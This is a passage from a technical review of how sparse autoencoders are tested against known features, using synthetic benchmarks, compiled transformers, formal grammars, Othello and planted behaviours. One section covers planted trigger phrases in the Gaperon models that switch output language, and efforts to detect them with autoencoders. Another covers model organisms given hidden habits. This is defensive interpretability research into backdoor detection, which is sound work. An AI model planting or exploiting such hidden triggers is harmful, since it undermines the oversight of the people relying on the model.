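With a suitable sparsity penalty, Sharkey and colleagues' autoencoder found nearly all of the true directions. When the dictionary had as many features as the true list, penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked. Dictionaries up to eight times that size also worked, although larger ones needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors well but recovered the true directions poorly, as the researchers had feared it might. Their results on a small language model looked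 different enough from the synthetic ones that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

### Two scores for recovery

Matched cosine similarity measures whether a dictionary contains the right directions. It pairs each dictionary feature with a different true feature, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(j,i)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \lvert d_j \cdot t_i \rvert,$$

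where $L$ is the number of dictionary features, $N$ the number of true features, and $d_j$ and $t_i$ their directions, all of length 1. The abbreviation stands for mean correlation coefficient. Suppose there are two features of each kind, with these cosines:

| | True feature A | True feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Dictionary feature 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B gives an average of $(0.95 + 0.80)/2 = 0.875$. The other pairing gives $(0.30 + 0.60)/2 = 0.45$, so the score is 0.875. For thousands of features, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every pairing. If the dictionary is smaller than the true list, the leftover true features don't lower the score.

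Conjecture's report used a simpler score, the mean max cosine similarity, which averages each true feature's highest cosine with any dictionary feature. This score is also 0.875 for the table, but the two scores differ when one dictionary feature is the best match for several true ones. Suppose true features A and B are perpendicular, dictionary feature 1 points along the diagonal between them, and dictionary feature 2 is perpendicular to both. The simpler score is 0.71, because A and B both match dictionary feature 1. One-to-one matching gives only 0.35, which better reflects a dictionary that has merged two features into one and whose other feature matches neither.

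Firing F1 measures whether dictionary features are on at the right times. It treats each dictionary feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction is closest to its own, then computes F1 as in the earlier tests on text. The generator records exactly when each feature was on, so the test doesn't need a rule for identifying Arabic script or DNA. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses both scores to check the benchmarks that researchers apply to real models.

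### SynthSAEBench

Most synthetic tests of autoencoders have used a few independent features or a set-up made for a single paper. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench* in February 2026 as a larger, standard test. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active in an average sample. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them slightly further apart. After this, the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

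The generator draws one normally distributed number per feature and turns the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to fire in one sample in a thousand has a threshold of 3.09. Correlations between the numbers make some features tend to fire together. The base firing rates fall from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. That range would include the closing-tag feature, which we assumed earlier fires on one token in a thousand, but not the rarer *PLOS ONE* feature. Strengths average between 4 and 5, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so many of these features are fairly close to on/off switches.

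The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be on only when its parent is on, at most one child of a parent can be on at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. For example, a tree could have "HTML tag" at the root, "closing tag" below it and "closing paragraph tag" below that. This kind of structure leads to feature absorption. The generator raises the children's firing rates in advance so that these rules don't make them too rare.

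Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 features, deliberately too small to cover the list, because they think dictionaries for real models are always too small. They varied the average number of active features from 15 to 45 and trained five autoencoders at each setting. The Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best matched cosine similarity, although its reconstruction was poor. Its first 128 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This pushes common, general features to the front of the dictionary, where more specialised ones can't replace them.

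JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar results, with reconstruction and recovery both between those of the other types. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, so the number kept can differ between samples. For all types, allowing more active features raised recall and lowered precision.

Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method can extract most of the information about these features from the activation vectors. The generator represents the features as linear directions, so nonlinear features can't explain disappointing autoencoder results here, though they are a common explanation for such results on real models.

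To compare on-off and graded features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the firing strengths from 0.5 to 10. Matched cosine similarity improved, but F1 fell for every type of autoencoder. They suggest that large variation makes directions stand out but makes weak firings hard to tell from interference. Part of the drop may occur because the generator sets negative strengths to zero, which affects about a third of them when the mean is 4 to 5 and the standard deviation is 10. Still, a feature with a steady strength should be easier to detect than one that is often weak, which is encouraging for the closing-tag feature.

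### Reconstructing without learning the features

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder picks its active features one at a time. It finds the dictionary direction that best fits the activation vector, subtracts the vector's component along that direction, and repeats this on the remainder until it has picked $k$ times. In *SynthSAEBench* it had the best reconstruction of any autoencoder type, but its F1 and matched cosine similarity were poor.

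Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features, so features overlapped more when there were fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other autoencoders reconstructed the data less well, but Matching Pursuit reconstructed it better, even as its F1 and matched cosine similarity fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

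A rough calculation with a dictionary of 4,096 random directions, unrelated to the true features, shows how this can happen. In 768 dimensions, the direction closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with it, so subtracting the component along that direction removes about 1.7% of the vector's squared length. After 25 picks, about 35% is gone. In 256 dimensions, the closest cosine is about 0.22, each pick removes about 5%, and 25 picks remove over 70%. The random dictionary would therefore reconstruct about twice as well in 256 dimensions as in 768.

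The same problem limited a later attempt to improve on the benchmark results. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, Chanin (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose and test changes in a loop, with occasional human suggestions. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the classifiers, and matched cosine similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, was an encoder that corrects its first estimate of the activations over a few steps. With more than three steps, the autoencoder explained more variance but no longer tracked the true features well. Chanin suspects that many of the gains are specific to this benchmark, and early tests on real language models were inconclusive.

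The matched cosine similarity of 0.84 is better than it looks. Chanin also trained a dictionary of the same size using the true activations, so that every feature fired at exactly the right times, and it reached only about 0.87. A dictionary that is too small has an incentive to mix features. Suppose a parent feature always fires with exactly one of its four children, each equally often and at the same strength as the parent, and the dictionary has room only for the parent. If all five directions are perpendicular, the vector that minimises the squared error is the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. Its cosine with the parent is

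$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times (1/4)^2}} \approx 0.89,$$

even though the dictionary feature fires perfectly. This is one reason to report both scores.

### The synthetic experiment in Sanity Checks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found much worse recovery. They generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with log-normal strengths and an average of 20 active features per sample. Their dictionaries also had 3,200 features and an average of 20 active, so limited capacity could not explain a failure to recover the true features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

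In the "constant" setting, every feature has the same probability of being on, 0.00625, but feature strengths vary, and so does the number of features on, which is between about 16 and 24 in most samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in this setting but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them.

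TopK keeps exactly 20 features in every sample, but exactly 20 are on in only about 9% of samples, so having the right number of active features doesn't explain its success. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit helps by leaving less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK can use 30 features on a sample that its dictionary fits badly and offset this by using 10 on another, whereas TopK must use 20 every time. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

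In the second setting, firing probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, while the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four explained roughly 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, regardless of how often it fires. With these probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. So TopK missed more than half of the features, but probably only a tiny share of those active in a typical sample. The missing features still matter to anyone looking for one of them. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43%, the cutoff would be about nine firings in ten thousand samples, and a closing-tag feature that fires on one token in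 a thousand would barely be included. For the other three types, the cutoff would be around three firings in a hundred samples.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones if it is close to the best possible for its size. Larger dictionaries recover less common ones too. One of the conditions is that no two features always fire together. The theory fits the order in which Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered features, but it doesn't explain why the autoencoders stopped so early when their dictionaries had room for every feature.

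### How hard are the two tests?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features, unlike theirs, don't fire independently. *SynthSAEBench* includes correlation and hierarchy, but it is easier in another respect. If $n$ features with random directions in $D$ dimensions are on at similar strengths, the false readings on a feature that is off have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/D}$ times the strength of a real firing.

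| | *SynthSAEBench* | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average number on | 34 | 20 |
| Dictionary size | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Average cosine with the closest neighbour | 0.15 | about 0.36 |
| Spread of false readings, relative to a firing | about 0.21 | about 0.45 |
| Correlation and hierarchy | yes | no |

False readings with a spread of 0.45 are a serious problem when 3,180 features are off and only 20 are on. Even with the right directions, the 20 strongest readings in a sample would include only about 7 of the 20 features that are on. A perfect dictionary would therefore have a poor F1, and reconstruction error probably favors the true directions only weakly. This makes the three failures less surprising, but it also makes TopK's success harder to explain.

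Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because dictionaries for real models often have that ratio. But overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the ratio. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, random directions at the same ratio would have an average cosine of only about 0.09 with their closest neighbours. The spread of false readings also depends on how many features are on, which nobody knows for a real model. With 160 features on, one of the settings they used for their Gemma dictionaries, the spread would be about 0.26, which is closer to that in *SynthSAEBench* than to that in their own synthetic data.

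They also ran their four types of autoencoder on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Here $k$ is the target number of active features, and recovery is the mean max cosine similarity.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
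| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again did best, and it did better with 100 active features than with 20, although the true average is 34. This is further evidence that its advantage doesn't come from matching the true number of active features. The Matryoshka autoencoder came last, although it did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups used different recovery scores and training procedures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and added a training term that helped the Matryoshka autoencoder use more of its features. Because the ranking reversed on the same data, it is as much evidence about training as about the types of autoencoder. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage for TopK, and they attribute its success on synthetic data to the simplicity of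 that data.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against treating such percentages as a single recovery rate, because the generators, autoencoders and matching rules all differ. The 7–9% figure comes from one generator with unusually strong interference. The finding that good reconstruction can coexist with poor recovery is much better supported, because it appeared in the 2022 report, *SynthSAEBench*, and Korznikov and colleagues' data, with different autoencoders each time.

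### Features without predictions

In all of these experiments, a random number generator determines which features are on, and only the autoencoder uses the resulting vector. There are no tokens and no unembedding matrix, so the features have no logit weights and no effect on any next-token prediction. An investigator could add a closing-tag feature with one fixed strength and check whether an autoencoder finds its direction, fires at the right times and keeps its on and off values distinct. But removing the feature would not change any probabilities, and its determination score would be undefined. Testing feature removal and the determination score requires a model whose output depends on known features.

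## Building models with known features

Researchers can build a whole model with known features by writing its weights themselves, training a network to imitate a program, training a model on text that follows known rules, or planting a rule in an otherwise ordinary language model. The later options give more realistic models, but researchers know less about what happens inside them.

### Compiling a program into weights

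*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A select-aggregate operation chooses positions and combines their values, as an attention head does. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, like an MLP. A program that detects the closing tag `</p>` would need two select-aggregate operations to fetch the previous two tokens, and an elementwise operation to check that the last three tokens are `</`, `p` and `>`.

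Tracr first builds a graph of the program's variables and works out which values each one can take. It translates each operation into an attention or MLP block and assigns the blocks to layers. It then gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and converts the result into weight matrices. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for a variable that is 1 when the current token is "x", and one for the answer. The variable for "x" is a strictly on-off feature, and the investigator knows its direction, its two values and every component that uses it.

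Tracr sets the weights so that the model outputs the right label, but it doesn't set them to produce particular probabilities. To get the 70/20/10 split, an investigator would have to set the output weights by hand, using the logit differences of $-1.25$ and $-1.95$ calculated earlier. Compiled models have no layer normalisation, so these differences would give exactly the right ratios, as long as nothing else affected the three tokens' logits.

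Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. An autoencoder therefore has little to separate. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with the other weights frozen. The counting program worked about as well in 6 dimensions as in 14.

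Compression can also change how a model works. A compressed sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate on-off dimension for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single graded number. The compiler's labels were then wrong, and a method that correctly reported a graded feature would have scored lower. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar", partly because nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

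### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* is a set of 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow known programs. Eighty-five imitate models compiled by Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2. The training method uses interchange interventions, which run a model on one input but replace one internal value with its value from another input. For example, if the first input ends in `</p>` and the second in `<p>`, replacing the program's "closing tag" variable makes the program predict what follows an opening tag. Training pushes the network to change its prediction in the same way when the corresponding component's activations are replaced.

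For inputs $b$ and $s$, write $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the program's output on $b$ when variable $V$ takes its value from $s$, and use $N$ in the same way for the network. Two of the terms in the training loss are

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\, N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\, N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

where $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to $V$, $U$ is a component with no role in the program, and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. A third term trains the network to answer correctly without any swaps. The second term is Gupta and colleagues' addition to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the program still affected the output, even in networks that had perfect accuracy.

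Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until, on validation data, every swap inside the program had the right effect and no swap outside it changed the answer. These tests cover whole attention heads and MLPs but not the directions inside them. They could show that a particular MLP detects closing tags, but not that it does so along one direction or with only two values. A component outside the program may still contribute a constant. Replacing such components with their average activations had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as unreliable.

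In the example Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much as they are in a network trained normally on the same task, but the gradients are unusually small, possibly because training continued until the scores were perfect. This may partly explain the benchmark's main result, that a method that intervenes on connections directly found the circuits significantly better than two methods that rely on gradients. How a benchmark's models are trained can favour one method over another. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because each network performs one small task and has too few features.

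### Grammars with known rules

Researchers who train a model on artificial text know the rules that generated the text, but they still have to find out what the model computes. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech. More than 99% of what the models generated followed the rules. In the English fragment, only a noun can follow an adjective, wherever the adjective appears. Adjectives are therefore much like closing paragraph tags, except that they allow ten next tokens instead of three.

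Autoencoders trained on the first layer's output had features that matched the grammars closely. The correlation between a feature's activation and its rule was 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, and 0.81 for a bracket feature, the lowest listed. But when Menon and colleagues held the adjective feature at strengths from minus its maximum to plus its maximum, the mix of parts of speech in the generated text hardly changed. In the arithmetic language, one feature fired when exactly one more expression was needed (a correlation of 0.97), but changing its strength did not affect how many expressions the model then wrote.

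Redundancy could explain this. The autoencoder with the 0.985 correlation kept 128 features active at a time to represent a vector of only 128 dimensions, so many other features could have carried the same information. Menon and colleagues didn't check this by removing several features together. Their remedy was to add a term to the autoencoder's loss that makes mixtures of features have predictable effects. If $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the feature strengths at two tokens and $g$ is the rest of the model, the term is the mean squared difference between

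$$g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2),$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The new autoencoders had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did change the output. Turning up the adjective feature produced more nouns, though the text also became much less grammatical.

According to Menon and colleagues, these are the three parts of speech after which the next-token distribution is always the same, so the model can predict the next token without using earlier words. They suggest the new term favours such features because their effect on the output is closer to linear. If so, the term might also help find a closing-tag feature, once attention has gathered the pieces of the tag. But it would be a poor general test because it would tend to miss features that act through attention.

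### Othello and rules about the board

Board games have more complicated rules than these grammars, but a program can still check every position. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis, cites earlier work in which transformers trained on chess or Othello moves learned to track the board. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on about 5.7 million random games of Othello on a 6×6 board. Because the games were random, the model had no strategy to learn. At a position with $k$ legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the model's top $k$ predictions were legal.

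Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP and an SAE on the residual stream after each layer, then used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as "the last move was on square 32", to try to predict when each feature fires. Each predictor was a decision tree with at most ten yes-or-no questions on any path. For each feature, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best tree if none reached that score.

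| Layer | Transcoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | SAE features with F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

The fall from 58.1% to 1.8% depends a good deal on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.90, layer 5 does better than layers 2 to 4, although Zhang notes that most of its trees are too deep for a person to understand. Layer 5 also has over eleven times as many features as layer 0, so the number above 0.99 falls only from 150 to 53. The decline is still steep among the features that matter most. When Zhang removed the least active features for as long as accuracy held up, 150 of the 291 features left in layer 0 matched a rule at 0.99, compared with 2 of the 800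 left in layer 5. The later layers must compute which moves are legal by checking lines of pieces in several directions, which short trees describe badly.

The F1 scores come from samples with equal numbers of positions where the feature fires and where it doesn't, so they overstate how well the trees predict rare features. The trees also predict only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. One layer-0 feature fires until someone has played on either of two squares, and its tree had a perfect F1, but in the game Zhang examined, the feature's strength varied from 5.6 to 10.4 while it was on.

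Some of these features clearly affect the output. In layer 0, Zhang swapped the activations of the features for "the move is 32" and "the move is 18" just after a move on square 32. The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, removing nine features for an opponent's piece on one square raised the probability of a move that is legal only without that piece from 0.02% to 7.4%. The probability of moves that need the piece fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the model had other information about that square. All six of Zhang's experiments used the same game, so they are better as demonstrations than as estimates of how often features have such effects.

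Knowing the rules of Othello doesn't reveal how the model applies them. According to two analyses Zhang cites, similar models rely on many local rules of thumb rather than one coherent picture of the board. A closing-tag model could also take a shortcut, such as checking only for `p` followed by `>`. It would then predict correctly after every `</p>` but go wrong after `<p>`. An investigator who tested only closing paragraph tags would conclude that the model had learned the rule. Even if the model has learned the right rule, a feature that matches it may have no effect, as with the adjective feature.

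### Trigger phrases in language models

Planting a trigger gives an otherwise ordinary language model a known rule. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

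In the September 2026 study, researchers trained autoencoders on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and ranked features by their precision, recall and F1 as detectors of each trigger. A good detector had to fire on the last token of the trigger in 5,000 triggered prompts. It also had to stay off in 10,000 ordinary translation requests and about 100 million tokens of training text with the triggers removed. The translation requests matter because a feature that also fires on them may represent French, or translation, rather than the trigger. This test is much harder than one with balanced samples, because a precision of 0.998 with full recall allows only about ten false alarms in all that text.

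To test what the features do, Antoun and colleagues removed up to ten of the best detectors at once from triggered prompts, and activated single features in 100 prompts without a trigger. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the larger model, using autoencoders trained with the triggers in about 1% of their text. Numbers in the same row may come from different autoencoders.

| Language | Where the autoencoder reads | Best F1 | Prompts switched by forcing a feature on | Fall in switching after removal |
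|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Removing perfect detectors from layer 15's attention and MLP outputs had almost no effect. This makes sense because earlier layers have already put the trigger's information into the residual stream, where it remains.

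The large effects in the residual stream are hard to interpret. The autoencoder with the best French result was trained with a target of only one active feature per token. Removing that feature at the end of the trigger therefore removes nearly everything the autoencoder had kept about that position, which might disable the trigger whatever the feature represents. In the full results, this autoencoder's best detector of the French trigger was also its best detector of the German one. The French score couldn't reveal this because the texts without the French trigger didn't contain the German one either. The feature seems to represent "one of the triggers", so something else must determine the output language.

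Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because it made up less than 1% of the models' training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder trained without any triggers had a feature that switched 93% of prompts to German. Its reconstructions also completely stopped the German trigger from working, so the autoencoder probably had an ordinary German feature and none for the trigger. Like the German neuron in Pythia 70M, these features favour a language without determining the next token.

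### How the training recipe changes the results

Researchers often test interpretability tools on triggers and other behaviours planted in a model. They usually plant these by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of fine-tuning makes the behaviour easier to find. A model organism is a model that researchers have given some behaviour in order to study it. The team gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military.

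They trained each habit into models in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, documents that imply the habit, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, called "integrated", they added examples of the habit to the model's original training on pairs of better and worse answers, where the examples made up less than 2.5% of the data. A habit that appears more often is easier to find, so they adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

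The recipe still made a large difference. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It led to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time for models made with the integrated recipe. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, and the average for the new models was 16.3%. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide a habit, sometimes made it easier to find. The ranking of the recipes also changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, though they checked this for only one habit.

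Sparse autoencoders did poorly. Szablewski and colleagues looked for features whose labels related to the habit and whose activations had increased in training. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise level, and only just (0.062 against 0.057). On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five of the submarine models they tested scored above it. The single ready-made dictionary they used, with 16,384 features, was trained on the original Gemma model and may have had no feature for the new habit. Still, a search for a planted closing-tag feature should use text that contains closing tags.

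### Planting the closing-tag rule

An investigator could plant the closing-tag rule by training a small language model from scratch on a corpus in which a line break, an opening tag or another closing tag follows every `</p>`, chosen at random with the 70/20/10 split. Training from scratch avoids the traces that narrow fine-tuning may leave. The tokeniser must always make the tag's final `>` a separate token and begin each of the three continuations with its own single token. Many tokenisers would merge some of these pieces.

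The draw must not be predictable from the earlier text. Suppose a script wraps 10% of paragraphs in an extra `<div>` so that it has an element to close afterwards. The model can then predict the closing tag from the open `<div>` with near certainty, so the proportions are no longer fixed. One solution is to put *every* paragraph inside at least one other element and make the draw only after writing `</p>`. If the draw selects a closing tag, the script closes the innermost element and opens a new one before the next paragraph. Documents should never end directly after `</p>`, since that would add a fourth outcome.

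The insertion rate has to be high enough for the model to learn the proportions. At one tag per thousand tokens, a corpus of a billion tokens has a million tags, and the share of opening tags will be within about 0.1 percentage points of 20%. At one per million, there are only a thousand tags, and chance could easily move that share by 2 points. Very rare triggers may also fail altogether. The training text for the Apertus models included 50 trigger conversations repeated twice, but Antoun and colleagues found in early tests that the models didn't respond to their trigger reliably. Training models at several rates, such as one tag per thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, would show how rare the tags can become before the model, or the autoencoder, misses the rule.

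The corpus also needs near misses, which share part of the tag but have different continuations.

| Shortcut the model might learn | Text that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Any `>` | `x > 3` in code |
| `p` followed by `>` | `<p>` |
| Any closing tag | `</div>` |
| Any `</p` | `</pre>` |

The near misses should be at least as common as the closing paragraph tags, or training will do little to make the model distinguish them. It would be especially useful for the same three tokens to follow `</div>` in the proportions 10/70/20, because a model that confused the two tags would then predict the right tokens but with the wrong probabilities. Any test of an autoencoder should also include the near misses, so that a general closing-tag feature isn't mistaken for a paragraph-tag feature, as the shared trigger feature was mistaken for a French one.

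To test the rule on held-out data, the investigator could leave all closing paragraph tags out of some kinds of page, such as recipes, and see whether the rule still holds there. A control model trained on the same pages without the rule would show how much of the behaviour comes from ordinary HTML. It would also provide a baseline for leakage, meaning a higher probability of the three tokens in places where the rule doesn't apply. In a similar check, Szablewski and colleagues found that their trained models showed the planted habit on an average of 0.14% of unrelated prompts.

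The last step is to confirm that the model has learned the proportions, using several thousand tags from different held-out pages. The investigator should record how much probability goes to tokens outside the three, then rescale the three probabilities to sum to 1. If $t$ is the target distribution, $p_x$ the rescaled prediction in context $x$ and $\bar p$ the average prediction over $n$ contexts, then

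$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \text{KL}(p_x \,\Vert\, t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \text{KL}(p_x \,\Vert\, \bar p) + \text{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, t).$$

The first term on the right is the determination score, which measures how much the prediction varies with context. The second is the error in the average prediction. For example, suppose the model predicts 72/18/10 on half of the pages and 60/30/10 on the rest. The total is 0.0152 nats, of which 0.0103 comes from variation between pages and 0.0049 from the error in the average, 66/24/10. More training might correct either kind of error, but only the first kind means that the rest of the page still influences the prediction.

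A model that passes these checks has learned the rule, but may not represent it as a single on-off feature. If an autoencoder finds no such feature, a linear probe trained on the tags and near misses can again help show whether the autoencoder is at fault. If the probe also fails, the model may have spread the rule over several layers or represented it nonlinearly. Planting the same rule by fine-tuning an already trained model until it reaches a similar determination score would also be useful, since a method that finds the feature in one model may not find it in the other.

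## Judging whether a test on known features says anything about real models

Suppose an investigator plants a closing-tag feature in a model, trains two types of autoencoder on the model's activations, and finds that one type scores higher. Before relying on that type elsewhere, the investigator needs to know whether the score measures how well an autoencoder recovers features, and whether the same type would also do better in a model whose features nobody planted.

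### Checking benchmark scores against known features

Researchers can't compute matched cosine similarity or firing F1 for the true features of an ordinary language model, so they compare autoencoders by indirect scores, many from a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin checked three of these scores against known features.

Sparse probing trains a classifier on only a few dictionary features, here the $k$ that best separate examples of a concept from other text.

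Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether a dictionary keeps related concepts apart. It trains a classifier for each of four professions, then removes the $N$ features that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the other three. If the nurse classifier's accuracy falls by 20 points and the others fall by an average of 2 points, the score is 0.18.

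Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with misleading training data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. A classifier trained on this data to identify doctors may rely on gender. SCR removes the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much this closes the accuracy gap with a classifier trained on unbiased data. If removing the features raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the unbiased classifier reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

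Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, five types at seven levels of sparsity each, on the *SynthSAEBench* data and built artificial versions of these tasks. Sparse probing involved detecting whether a known feature, or a combination such as "A or B", was on. The combinations represent human concepts that match no single feature. For example, "the letter L" might cover separate features for capital and lower case. As a control, some tasks used rarer features that the dictionaries presumably had no room for. A good metric shouldn't track feature recovery on those tasks.

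The table gives the rank correlation between each score and matched cosine similarity. The correlation is 1 if both measures rank the autoencoders in the same order and $-1$ if the orders are opposite. With 35 autoencoders, values between about $-0.33$ and 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

| Score | $k=1$ or $N=10$ | $k=4$ or $N=100$ | $k=16$ or $N=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
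| Sparse probing, single features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but it can't separate good autoencoders from very good ones. With $k = 16$, almost all exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, while their matched cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also tracked firing F1 less well, with a correlation of $-0.22$ at $k = 16$, because the classifier fits its own threshold, which can exclude weak false firings. Chanin counted a score as successful if it tracked either measure of recovery, which is a lenient standard for anyone who wants to know exactly when a closing-tag feature fires.

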